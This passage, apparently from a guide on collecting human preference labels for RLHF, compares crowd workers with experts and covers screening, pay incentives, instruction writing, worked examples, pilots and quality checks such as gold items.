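More time doesn't help workers who have never learned the standard they are meant to apply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts at rating how well a message offers emotional support. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. Median agreement was only 0.33, and the workers tended to find more empathy than the experts did. The experts were applying specific theories of empathic communication that the workers had no formal training in, so averaging ratings from more workers would only have given a more precise measure of the workers' own idea of empathy.

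The crowd did much better on hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) recruited proficient German speakers to label TikTok content, then had an expert relabel 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

Individual workers did less well. Their average kappa was 0.47 with each other and 0.65 with the expert. We would expect workers to agree more with the expert than with one another if they mostly share the expert's standard but each make some mistakes of their own, because a comparison between two workers includes both workers' mistakes. A majority vote works well in that situation, but it would not have improved the empathy ratings.

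Before spending much money, a project can test whether more workers would help by having an expert and several workers answer the same items, perhaps a hundred of them. If the majority answers are close to the expert's although individual workers' answers aren't, more workers will help. If the majority answers also differ from the expert's in a consistent direction, the project needs better instructions, different workers or a different question.

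### Crowd workers and experts on the same chatbot answers

The comparisons above are about rating or classifying single messages. MultiPref, a public dataset of preference labels for language models, allows a more direct test, because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled every pair of answers. It has 10,461 pairs from six models, and the workers used a five-point scale running from a clear preference for one answer to a clear preference for the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, count 227 workers and 5,323 prompts. (They describe the 10,461 as responses, but that would be too few to give each prompt two different answers, so they are presumably pairs.)

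Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used the dataset to test how much the labels depend on whether a project hires crowd workers or experts. The two labelers in a group often disagreed, leaving no majority, so the main analysis keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. Usually one group called a tie and the other didn't, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, about 265, they chose opposite winners.

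Each group was sure of its answers on these pairs, so the groups may well disagree more across the whole dataset. It is hard to say how much more, because they picked opposite winners on anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8% of all 10,461 pairs, depending on how one treats a split between two people. The groups also disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close, so pairing a strong model with a weak one apparently doesn't make the question easy enough for everyone to give the same answer.

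However, when Jha ranked the six models by win rate, the crowd's labels and the experts' labels gave the same order. The two results are compatible because reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two models are compared 1,000 times and the groups pick opposite winners in 92 comparisons. If the experts prefer the first model in 50 of those and the crowd prefers it in the other 42, its win rate differs between the groups by only 0.8 percentage points.

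Such a shift can change a model's rank only if another model's win rate is very close. In MultiPref, changing groups moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and most gaps between neighbouring models were 2.5 points or more. One gap was 0.8 points, and Jha estimates that those two models had a 38% chance of swapping places, though they didn't. The ranking stayed the same partly by luck and partly because there were so few models. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change position is 86%, and with twenty it is over 99.9%.

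Someone who only wants to know which of two very different models people prefer can therefore use either crowd workers or experts. The choice matters more when training a reward model, because the model learns from the individual pairs. Random differences would still average out, but if experts regularly mark down something that crowd workers overlook, such as a confident false claim, a reward model trained on crowd labels will learn to overlook it too. Jha expects reward models to inherit the difference but didn't train one. Three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

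None of this shows that the experts were right. Two experts looking at the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, for reasons discussed with the measurement of agreement. If a project pays for only one expert label per pair, a second expert might well reject that label.

### Where to find the workers

On an open marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, anyone who meets a few conditions can take the task. Recruiting this way is quick to set up and suits short, self-explanatory questions like those about the robots. Researchers have little contact with the workers and may never get the same person twice, so the task page has to contain nearly all the training.

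A vetted panel such as Prolific lets a project select registered participants by traits such as language, country and education, but the selection relies on what people report about themselves. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't and 80.8% for local students with a background in the subject. The researchers suspect that the panel's description of the expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. A ten-item test would have been more informative than the profile.

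A managed vendor recruits, trains and supervises workers. This saves the client much work, but the client may know little about who produced the labels, how the vendor trained them or what they earned, unless the contract requires the vendor to report it. Jha could analyze MultiPref only because it records each person's labels, and had to drop another public dataset, HelpSteer2, because it contains only combined scores. The client should therefore ask for individual labels, each with an anonymous worker number.

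Researchers choose the members of a small trained team themselves and can talk to them. Wen and colleagues did this with their freelancers and students, giving them practice items and checking their error rates. A small team is the natural choice when the standard takes days to learn, but it represents only a few people's opinions and can't produce labels very fast. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a comparison of ways to label opinions in text, got its best labels from an expert, but the expert had time for only part of the work. The students and crowd workers mostly had little or no labelling experience, and some consistently misread the guidelines in the same way.

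Results from marketplaces and panels are mixed. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers using the same written rules agreed with human coders less than language models did, on both easy and difficult texts. The German hate speech workers also came from Prolific, but their majority vote nearly matched the expert's labels. No study here tested all four channels on the same task, so a pilot with the actual task is a better guide than a channel's reputation.

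Which workers are suitable also depends on which of Coyne's three roles they have. Those who stand in for the designers should be whoever is likely to reproduce the designers' judgements, while those who decide on the public's behalf have to be a random or representative sample of the public.

### Screening for agreement

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly by how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own. But Anthropic's researchers chose not to filter workers on agreement when they built their assistant in 2022.

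Selecting workers who agree with the researchers suits projects where workers stand in for the designers. It also makes the later labels more uniform, which can mislead. If a project admits only people who share its researchers' view of when an answer is too cautious, they will agree with one another about caution, but their agreement is not evidence of what users think. Selecting workers without regard to agreement keeps other opinions in the data but also lets in careless workers. The project then has to distinguish disagreement from carelessness in other ways, such as by checking whether a worker's answers are consistent or whether their written reasons make sense.

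Neither project trained the same model once with screened workers and once with unscreened ones, so we can't tell which approach was better by comparing their finished chatbots, which differed in too many other ways.

Researchers who screen applicants need a long enough test. Suppose the test has 20 questions and requires 15 correct answers. An applicant who would agree with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run fails one time in five, and one who would agree 60% of the time passes one time in eight. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 38, the better applicant still fails about one time in five, but the weaker one passes only about 1% of the time. If most applicants are weak, half of those who pass the shorter test could be people it was meant to exclude.

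Very short tests are common on marketplaces because each worker stays for only a few minutes. Balsells and colleagues put four questions with known answers into each set of 12, and allowed one mistake and one "I don't know". They excluded 12 of 78 workers. A worker choosing left or right at random would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time, so if all 12 were guessing, about five other guessers probably passed. HuGE-style training can tolerate a few guessers, but a reward model is less protected against them.

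The screening questions should also be moderately difficult for the job. A test with only obvious questions will catch people who aren't reading but won't distinguish good judges from mediocre ones. If the questions are all disputed, the test mostly selects people who share the researchers' taste.

### Pay and what it rewards

Good pay can attract capable people and keep them, but it can't make up for too little time. Balsells and colleagues paid $0.50 for a set of 12 questions that took two minutes, or $15 an hour. Torne and colleagues used unpaid volunteers, who still gave useful labels because recognising an open microwave is easy. Wen and colleagues paid their reading evaluators $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so even someone who used the full three minutes and got everything wrong would have earned $30 an hour. These evaluators were the best paid of the three groups,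 but they were wrong two times in five because they had three minutes to read 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes.

The advertised rate is often higher than what a worker earns. A worker who spends ten unpaid minutes reading instructions and then two minutes on a single $0.50 set earns $2.50 an hour. If they do 20 sets, they earn $12 an hour. Unpaid training therefore lowers hourly pay most in short jobs, and it gives workers a good reason to skim the instructions that the labels depend on.

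Workers complain about low pay, unpaid training and unexplained scores. Their accounts are direct evidence of working conditions and reason enough to change them. The accounts also describe plausible ways these conditions could lead to bad labels, but they can't show how large the effect is. Measuring it would require giving similar workers the same task while varying the pay or the explanation of the score, and none of the experiments in this section did so. The belief that fair pay improves labels is therefore reasonable but untested here.

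A payment rule changes which answer earns a worker the most. Wen and colleagues asked their programming evaluators how confident they were and paid them as follows.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50%, unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator who has no idea whether a program works earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting ignorance. Claiming certainty pays best whenever the evaluator's real confidence is 50% or higher. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn that the stated confidence shouldn't be read as a probability. The payment rule was the same before and after RLHF, so it doesn't explain why the errors increased, but it could easily make evaluators seem surer of their mistakes than they were.

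The same thing can happen in any project that scores workers by agreement or speed and doesn't tell them exactly how. A worker who suspects that "tie" counts against them will stop using it, and the dataset will show preferences that nobody had. Before collecting data, it's worth checking whether the scoring rule favors guessing over admitting uncertainty, and changing the rule if it does.

### What is left for generalists

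During 2025 and 2026, developers' demand shifted towards specialists such as programmers, scientists and doctors. The errors that remain in a strong model's answers are increasingly ones that lay readers can't see, such as a wrong step in a proof. Paying specialists to look for these errors makes sense, provided they also get enough time. The programming students knew their field and still misjudged nearly a third of the programs before RLHF.

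Generalists remain useful for tasks similar to those they have done well. They can tell whether a robot is making progress, and whether a German-speaking audience would take a comment as an insult. They can also report whether an explanation is clear to them, which is hard for an expert to judge. A project can use both experts and generalists, with a chemist checking whether an answer is true and an ordinary reader saying whether it is understandable.

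Nobody is an expert on what the public wants, so it makes sense to put questions about values to ordinary people, provided they have opinions on them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people will answer a question on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from the wording. They found inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets that leaned in particular directions, so these don't simply cancel out. Even in a perfectly representative sample, people can't report views they don't hold. Most people can say whether they would want a twelve-year-old to read an answer, but asking "Is this answer harmful?" may produce little more than a reaction to the word "harmful".

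## Writing instructions and worked examples

Asking "Is this answer harmful?" leaves workers to guess whose idea of harm to use. They could apply the company's policy, their own judgement or their impression of what most people think, and the same person may answer differently depending on which one they use. The project team has to choose a standard before writing the rest of the instructions.

### Whose standard to apply

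Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot names two and explains what happens when they are mixed. A project could ask workers any of these questions about the answer.

| Question | What the worker provides | What the instructions need |
|---|---|---|
| Does our safety policy allow this answer? | The designers' standard, applied to a new case | The policy, and worked examples with the designers' answers |
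| Is the chemistry correct? | Evidence about a fact | Reliable sources, enough time and an "I don't know" button |
| Would most people in your country object to this answer? | Evidence about a community | A clear description of the community |
| Should a chatbot be allowed to give this answer? | The worker's own view, counted as a vote | An explanation of how the project will use the votes |

Coyne suggests similar wordings for the different roles, and the last column shows what each would need. A worker might well think that the policy forbids the answer, that the chemistry is right, that hardly anyone would object and that the chatbot should be free to give it. If the only instruction is to say whether the answer is "harmful", the worker has to choose which of these opinions to report, and the next worker may choose another.

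An expert's worked answer to the policy question teaches workers the policy. But when a project wants workers' own views, showing them an example answer before they vote means their opinions are no longer independent, and Coyne considers this incompatible with treating them as representatives of the public. Such a project can still use an example on an unrelated topic to explain the buttons.

Real instructions often leave the workers' role unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT workers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a worker reading this can't tell whether to follow company policy, community standards or personal judgement, and that the labels will reflect a mixture of these. He suspects that such wording partly explains why workers agree so little, but he doesn't test this. Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless"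 for themselves, but also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, where the researchers' opinions could influence the workers.

Coyne's remedy is to ask about each quality separately. For a medical chatbot, the designers can set the tone, people who can check a dose can judge accuracy, and a sample of the public can judge what is offensive. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each answer counts.

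### The walker's rules

The Uni-RLHF workers had the simplest of these roles, since they only had to apply the researchers' standard. Yuan and colleagues told them that the walker should move as far to the right as possible while using little energy, and gave these rules:

- If one robot walks normally and the other is about to fall or walks abnormally, for example on one leg, choose the normal one, even if it covers less distance.
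- If both walk steadily and normally, choose the one that goes further.
- If both nearly fall or walk abnormally, choose the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or goes further.
- If you still can't decide, you may choose "equal".

In a hypothetical pair of videos, the left robot hops on one leg and covers eight metres, while the right robot walks evenly and covers five. If the instructions said only "choose the better video", many workers would pick the left robot because it gets further. Others would pick the right one because it looks healthier, and neither group would be making a mistake. Under the full rules, the right robot wins because a normal gait comes before distance and hopping is abnormal. If both robots had walked evenly, the left one would have won because it went further.

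These rules are good, but they have gaps. The opening sentence mentions energy, but none of the rules after it do, and workers can't see how hard a motor is working. The third rule also doesn't settle which robot wins if both walk badly but one stays upright longer and the other goes further.

Workers also received two different definitions of "equal". Under the general instructions, they could choose it when both videos "perform similarly", but under the walker's rules they could choose it only as a last resort. If two robots walk normally and one finishes slightly ahead, the pair is a tie under the general instructions and a win for the leading robot under the walker's rules.

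Other instruction sheets have similar problems. Under the rules for the robot hand with a hammer, a deeper nail is better and dropping the hammer is worse, but they don't cover a hand that drives the nail deeper and then drops the hammer. In the dataset on the walker's attributes, "stride" means the greatest distance between the feet, yet workers had to give a falling robot the weaker mark for stride. A robot that falls with its legs wide apart therefore counts as having a short stride, and a model trained on these labels will partly learn to measure balance instead of stride.

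The Breakout sheet told workers to prefer the clip that scores more, so if they also watched the paddle, they went beyond its instructions. It might have been worth adding a rule for clips with equal scores, so that every worker judged them the same way.

### Speeds that nobody can see

The driving rules are ranked by priority, which resolves most conflicts between them. This is the order for cruising and for avoiding cars that cut in:

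1. A car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, and a car that leaves the road or crashes loses to one that avoids this.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, the faster car wins.
3. A car that always stays in the target lane beats one that doesn't.
4. If the cars spend about the same time in the target lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, workers may answer "equal".

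Suppose both cars stay in the lane and one is 1 metre per second faster. The difference is too small for the second rule and too large for the fourth, and the third doesn't separate the cars. Some workers will choose the faster car because the goal is to arrive quickly, and others will choose "equal". The left-turn sheet avoids this problem because the faster car wins whenever the safety rules don't separate the two.

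Because of the 3-metre threshold, a tiny difference in speed can also reverse the right answer. If one car stays in its lane at 10 metres per second and another drifts out of its lane at 12.9, the right answer is the first car. If the second car drives at 13.1, the right answer is the second car. Over five seconds, the drifting car travels 64.5 metres at the lower speed and 65.5 metres at the higher one.

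Printing the average speeds under the clips would let workers apply these thresholds, but a program could apply them without workers. Workers' time is better spent judging what is hard to calculate, such as whether an overtaking car would have frightened its passengers.

### Testing ways to train workers

Most of the experimental evidence on training crowd workers comes from tasks other than giving reinforcement learning feedback. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used questions that take several web searches to answer. They assigned American workers on Mechanical Turk to one of five kinds of training, each with at most two practice items, and then gave them five test questions.

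| Training | Workers who finished a test question | Correct answers | Paid per trained worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 48% | $0 |
| Solving two extra questions | 25% | 54% | $2.43 |
| Solving two, then seeing an expert's solutions | 26% | 51% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 52% | 61% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 44% | 55% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions helped most and cost the least, not counting the time spent writing them. Its improvement over no training was statistically significant, but its improvement over checking other workers' solutions was not.

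Because some workers dropped out of the long practice sessions, the true advantage of examples over extra practice may be larger than the table shows. Those who stayed were presumably more patient than those who left, and perhaps more able, but they still answered fewer questions correctly than workers who had read the examples.

Practice followed by an expert's solution did surprisingly badly, given that it combines two things that each seemed to help. Workers trained this way did best of all on one test question, with 84% correct, but only 26% got another right, compared with 43% of untrained workers. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that people compared their answer with the expert's, noticed a particular mistake and skipped the rest. That would explain why these workers were less likely to stop at an intermediate answer, a common error on most of the questions.

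The researchers repeated part of the experiment with new workers. This time, expert solutions led to 59% correct answers, and checking other workers' solutions led to 57%. The second figure rose to 59% when the researchers chose the other workers' solutions by length, with a short one first and a long one second. A subgroup of 34 workers who had checked a medium-length solution and then a long one reached 69%, but the researchers picked out this subgroup afterwards, so the result needs to be tested again.

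Longer solutions seemed to teach workers more, whether or not they reached the right answer, probably because they showed how much care the task required. Using incorrect examples would be risky in preference labelling, where an example with the wrong winner could teach workers the wrong rule. Workers rated the expert examples as most useful for understanding the task and least useful for improving their general search skills, so examples may help largely by showing workers what the researchers want.

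### Making workers correct their mistakes

Feedback to workers worked much better when they couldn't skip it. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016), workers read sentences about a person and a place and marked any relation between them, such as where the person was born or lived. They could mark only what a sentence stated directly. If it said that someone worked in Paris, they were not to mark Paris as the person's home, even if that was likely.

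In a method called Gated Instruction, workers first read a short definition, then labelled practice sentences and got an explanation after each mistake. They had to correct every error before continuing. They then answered five screening questions, also with feedback, and anyone who failed most of them had to leave. Workers could open the definitions with one click throughout the job.

To measure the effect, the team checked their labels and an earlier crowd's against 200 of the same sentences that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Precision, the share of marked relations that were correct, rose from 0.50 to 0.77. Recall, the share of correct relations that workers marked, rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The earlier project had taken a majority vote of five people per sentence, so its lower quality wasn't due to a lack of labels.

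The better labels also improved a program trained to find such relations. Trained on the same 10,000 sentences, the program scored 0.40 with the new labels and 0.31 with the old ones, on a scale that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

We can't tell how much of this was due to the tutorial, because the new project also screened workers more strictly and offered a bonus for finishing, and the researchers didn't test each change separately. They also generally kept only sentences that two workers agreed on, which would itself raise precision. The researchers' own labels followed the guidelines that the tutorial taught, so the workers had learned exactly what the test measured.

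Forced correction suits the driving rules, where a worker who chooses the crashed car has misread something, but not questions of opinion. If a worker finds a joke harmless and the tutorial blocks them until they click "offensive", they learn which answer the researchers want. Later labels will look more consistent, but partly because workers are hiding their views.

None of these workers was choosing between two outputs of an AI system. The left-turn test did involve preference labels, but it couldn't separate the effect of the examples from that of practice. Coyne writes that the field still needs empirical work on how instructions affect the people who follow them. For now it's reasonable to use worked examples in preference labelling because they are cheap and have helped elsewhere, but the gains may not be the same.

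### When workers copy the examples

Workers can also pick up patterns from examples that the instruction writers never meant to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test language models. They looked for a recurring phrase in the examples in each set of instructions. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one pattern, as did about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote.

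One dataset was meant to test common sense about how long events last. All three of its examples asked "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions, although people can ask about duration in many other ways. In the two datasets where researchers also collected questions without showing examples, the pattern was much less common in those questions, which suggests that the task alone doesn't explain it. Giving more examples didn't reliably help, and in several datasets with many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

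Unlike these workers, preference workers choose answers rather than write them, so they can't copy a phrase in the same way, but they could still learn a shortcut. If the longer answer wins in every worked example, a tired worker may conclude that longer is better, especially if the stated reasons are vague.

A small set of examples can easily contain misleading patterns by accident. If an irrelevant feature, such as being the clip on the left, has a 50% chance of matching the winner each time, then in 37.5% of five-example sets it will match the winner at least four times or the loser at least four times. With ten such features, a set of five examples would contain nearly four misleading patterns on average.

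Parmar and colleagues recommend building a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random sample. But when the task is preference labeling, workers may learn slightly different standards from different examples. Researchers who rotate examples should record which workers saw which ones, so they can check whether the examples caused a disagreement.

### Choosing the examples

The five examples below would suit the walker. They are invented, and no experiment has tested this particular selection.

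| Left robot | Right robot | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks evenly, 5 m | Hops on one leg, 8 m | Left | A normal gait comes before distance |
| Walks evenly, 5 m | Walks evenly, 7 m | Right | Both are normal, so distance decides |
| Stumbles early, 3 m | Stumbles late, 3 m | Right | Both are abnormal, and the right one stays upright longer |
| Leans forward but steps steadily, 6 m | Walks upright, 5 m | Left | A slight lean still counts as normal |
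| Walks evenly, 6 m | Walks evenly, 6 m | Equal | No rule separates them |

In the worked examples, left and right each win twice. The robot that goes further wins two comparisons and loses one, so choosing the longer distance doesn't always give the right answer. The first two examples differ mainly in how the right robot moves, which makes it obvious why the answer changes. A pair like this probably teaches the rule better than two unrelated clips, though that is a guess.

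The fourth example is the most useful because it settles a borderline case. The written rules don't define how far a robot may lean before its walk becomes abnormal, and careful workers would disagree about it. An obvious example, such as a robot walking beside one lying on its back, would only confirm what workers already knew. But if every example were borderline, workers might think every pair is hard to judge, so the set should keep one or two ordinary pairs.

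Each worked example should explain why its answer is correct. If an example only shows that a leaning robot beat one that travelled a metre less, workers can't tell whether leaning is acceptable or whether the extra distance made up for it. If the researchers can't agree on the reason for an answer, they should rewrite the rule before showing the example to workers.

Worked examples shouldn't be reused as gold items, the questions with known answers that measure workers' accuracy. If an example shows a video clip of a leaning robot, a worker who remembers it will answer correctly without understanding the rule. Near-copies, such as a mirror image of the clip or a chatbot answer with a few words changed, have the same problem.

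The right number of examples depends on how long the task is. Doroudi and colleagues tried one, two and three in a pilot and settled on two, because some workers thought it unreasonable to read three long solutions before starting. Yuan and colleagues used five, which is sensible for clips of a few seconds. Longer instructions also leave less time for judging. At four seconds a pair, ten minutes of reading takes as long as 150 judgements. An instruction sheet can stay short if the rules fit on one screen and rare cases are on a linked page that workers can open during the job.

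### Ties and rating scales

The instructions should also explain the answer buttons. With a separate "can't tell" button, workers don't have to press "equal" when they can't decide, and project staff can check the undecided answers for signs of a bad clip or a rule missing from the instructions.

Workers also need to know how small a difference still counts, because people often disagree about whether a pair is a tie, as the two groups in MultiPref did. Without a definition of a tie, each worker will invent their own. For short clips, the instructions could say that two clips are tied if the difference is visible only on replay. For chatbot answers, they could say that two answers are tied if they would serve the user equally well. These definitions are untested.

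A project can also ask workers to rate outputs one at a time, as in Yuan and colleagues' software, which lets them rate a clip "good", "average" or "bad". If every early clip shows a robot falling over, workers will rate them all "bad", and the ratings won't help the reward model distinguish between them. Comparisons could still identify the robot that fell last. But when workers compare two dangerous answers to a medical question, they still pick a winner, and the label doesn't record that neither answer was acceptable. Adding a yes-or-no question about whether the winner is safe to use would capture this.

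If a scale uses labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", the instructions need an example of each level to help workers apply them consistently. Otherwise, one worker may use "much better" for any difference they are sure about, while another saves it for serious failures.

### Running a pilot

A pilot is the cheapest way to find out whether instructions work. With short clips, if five workers each judge the same 50 pairs at ten seconds a pair, the pilot takes about 42 minutes of labour in total. The researchers should answer the same pairs first, without seeing anyone else's labels, and then ask the workers to explain the answers that differ.

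*Data Annotation as Measurement* by Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) lists five sources of trouble that are useful for sorting these differences. It draws on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on labelling projects. The driving examples here are invented.

| Source of trouble | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A worker chooses the car that crashed | Retrain the worker, or remove them if it continues |
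| Ambiguity | Both cars stay in the lane, one is 1 m/s faster, and no rule applies | Add the missing rule |
| Impossibility | The picture is too small to show whether two cars touched | Show a better picture or drop the pair |
| Subjectivity | Workers differ on how close a pass can be and still be safe | Define a safe distance |
| Identity | A worker lets a chatbot choose, though the project wants human preferences | Exclude the labels |

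A project that misreads why workers disagree can easily punish them for its own mistakes. According to Harvey and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work and withholding pay, although such disagreement usually points to unclear instructions or unusable data. If the driving rules have a gap, dismissing workers won't fix it. Subjective judgments also need care. It is right to define a safe distance if workers are meant to apply the designers' standard, but if the project wants to know what passengers find safe, the disagreement is part of the answer.

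Harvey and colleagues didn't test whether these remedies improve labels, and their ten interviewees were all researchers in North America. The classification is still helpful because it leads project teams to look for a cause before choosing a fix.

A pilot also supplies material for the final instructions. Liu and colleagues chose their screening questions based on the mistakes workers made in a preliminary experiment. Pairs that confused the pilot workers make good worked examples, once the researchers have agreed on the answer. Researchers should test the revised instructions on new workers, because the pilot workers have already heard the explanation.

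### Old labels after a change of rules

Even after a good pilot, a project may have to revise its rules during collection, as Yuan and colleagues did. Mixing labels made under the old and new rules can produce a reward model that follows neither. Suppose workers first judged the walker by distance and later by gait. If each rule accounts for half the labels on pairs like the hopping and walking robots, each robot wins half the time and the model learns that they are equally good. Filtering out unusual labels won't help if all the early workers followed the old rule correctly. Harvey and colleagues note that fixing labels when the right answers aren't known means changing the process and labelling again.

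Adding a rule to the instructions doesn't have to mean relabelling every pair. For example, a rule for cars whose speeds differ by 0.2 to 3 metres per second affects only pairs that can't be decided on safety or lane-keeping. A program could find these pairs in the simulator's records. If they made up 600 of 2,000 pairs, relabelling them at ten seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

It's harder to find the affected pairs when the outputs are chatbot answers. One option is to give new workers 100 random old pairs with the new instructions, and another 100 with the old instructions. The second group is necessary because some labels will change even under the same instructions. If 30 labels change under the new instructions and 12 under the old ones, the revision raised the share of changed labels by about 18 percentage points. With samples this small, the true figure could be from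 about 7 to 29 points, but even the low end would justify relabelling if the revision concerned something important, such as safety.

Saving the version of the instructions with every label is especially important when the agent keeps learning during collection. Workers then judge the agent's early, clumsy behaviour under the old rules and its later, better behaviour under the new ones. Without a version number and some old clips relabelled under the new rules, it's very hard to tell whether the labels changed because the agent improved or because the instructions changed.

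## Checking workers while the labels come in

A worker who did well in training can still get tired, forget a rule or start clicking at random. Checks during collection find such problems while there is still time to retrain the worker, fix an instruction or replace the labels cheaply. Yuan and colleagues used their expert-labelled items for such checks. The table lists seven common checks, and its descriptions are based on how each check works rather than on experiments.

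| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items, with a known expert answer | Guessing, misread rules, poor judgement | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Attention checks, which any reader gets right | Clicking without reading | Poor judgement by people who do read |
| The same item shown twice | Random answers, a standard that drifts | Mistakes the worker makes every time |
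| The same pair with left and right swapped | A habit of choosing one side | Other consistent mistakes |
| Time per item | Answers too fast for anyone to have looked | Slow carelessness |
| Written reasons | Misunderstood rules, empty explanations | Reasons invented after the choice |
| An audit by a second person | Plain mistakes, weak reasons | Mistakes that both people make |

### How many gold items a dismissal needs

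Suppose each gold item has two possible answers, so a guesser gets half right on average. The next table gives the chance that each of three kinds of worker reaches the pass mark, assuming all items are equally hard.

| Pass mark | Guesses | Right 75% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 63% | 92% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 41% | 96% |
| 42 of 50 | practically 0 | 9% | 94% |
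| 84 of 100 | practically 0 | 2% | 98% |

Five items are far too few to separate guessers from good workers. Suppose a tenth of the workers guess and the rest are right 90% of the time. With five items, nearly one guesser in five passes and one good worker in twelve fails, so 47% of the people who fail are good workers. With 20 items, that share is still 28%.

A second set of 20 gold items mostly solves this. If the project dismisses only people who fail both sets, it loses 0.2% of the workers who are right 90% of the time and catches nearly 99% of the guessers. So 40 gold items are enough to dismiss someone for guessing, but not for being mediocre, because a worker who is right 75% of the time fails both sets only a third of the time. Dismissing someone for mediocre work requires at least 50 items, and preferably 100.

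A project that tests workers often and dismisses them at their first failure will gradually lose good workers, because the chance of having failed at least once grows with every test. A worker who is right 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of failing a single 20-item test, but a 36% chance of failing at least one of ten such tests.

Collecting enough evidence can also take a long time. If one item in ten is gold, a worker reaches 50 gold items after 500 items. That takes about half an hour at four seconds per clip, but 42 hours at five minutes per chatbot comparison, and many workers will have left by then. On slow tasks, a few wrong gold answers are a reason to talk to the worker and perhaps send more gold items, but not to dismiss them.

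### Choosing fair gold items

Like screening questions, gold items shouldn't all be obvious. A worker who can tell a walking robot from a fallen one may do little better than chance when one robot has a slight limp, so hard items should be about as common among the gold items as they are in the real work.

Hard items are risky, though, because the answer key may be only one of several defensible answers, as the disagreements between MultiPref's experts suggest. A worker who matches the key on 90% of undisputed items has a 96% chance of matching it on at least 16 of 20 gold items if none are disputed. If 5 of the 20 are disputed and the worker matches the key on half of those, the chance falls to 64% through no fault of the worker.

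A hard item is fair if the written rules settle it and two experts, working separately, chose the same answer for the same reason. The hopping robot that goes further but loses to the walking one is a good example. If the experts split between "left" and "equal", the answer key can accept both and count only "right" as wrong. If many otherwise accurate workers miss the same item, the project should check the key, correct it if it is wrong, and rescore everyone who saw the item.

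### Checks without a right answer

A project that asks for opinions has no answer key, but it can still check whether workers are paying attention. Someone clicking at random passes a two-option attention check half the time, so one pass is weak evidence of attention. One failure is also weak evidence of carelessness, since careful workers sometimes make mistakes. If a careful worker misses 2% of these checks, they have a 26% chance of missing at least two out of 50. A rule such as removing workers after two failures should therefore depend on how many checks the worker has seen.

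Repeated items measure a worker's consistency. A worker who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will answer the same way both times on 82% of repeated two-option items. The figure is 63% for a worker who gives their usual answer 75% of the time, and 50% for one who clicks at random. These rates are closer together than the workers' scores on gold items would be, so it takes more repeated items than gold items to tell the workers apart. The second showing should come late enough that the worker has forgotten the first.

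Swapping left and right when a pair is shown the second time takes no extra work. A worker who always clicks "left" will then contradict themselves every time, whereas they would look perfectly consistent if the pair came back unchanged. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used this swap on an AI judge, showing GPT-4o each pair in both orders and recording a tie if its two answers conflicted.

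Time per item works best for catching workers who answer too fast. Someone who compares two four-second clips in one second can't have watched them in full. A minimum time is harder to set for text, because a worker may correctly reject an obviously bad answer after reading its first line. Long times are ambiguous, since the worker may be thinking hard or taking a break.

Written reasons show what the worker was thinking. "Left, because it went further" shows that the worker has forgotten the rule about gait, which the label alone would not show. But writing a sentence takes much longer than judging a clip, so most projects can collect reasons for only a sample of the labels. Checking workers by their written reasons also favours people who write easily.

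A second person can audit the labels or the reasons, but auditors make mistakes too. If a worker and an auditor are each right 90% of the time on two-option items, and err independently, they will disagree on 18% of the items, and the auditor will be wrong in half of those cases. A third person should look at a disagreement before it counts against the worker. It's also sensible for auditors to choose their own answer before they see the worker's, so that it doesn't influence them.

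### Community Alignment

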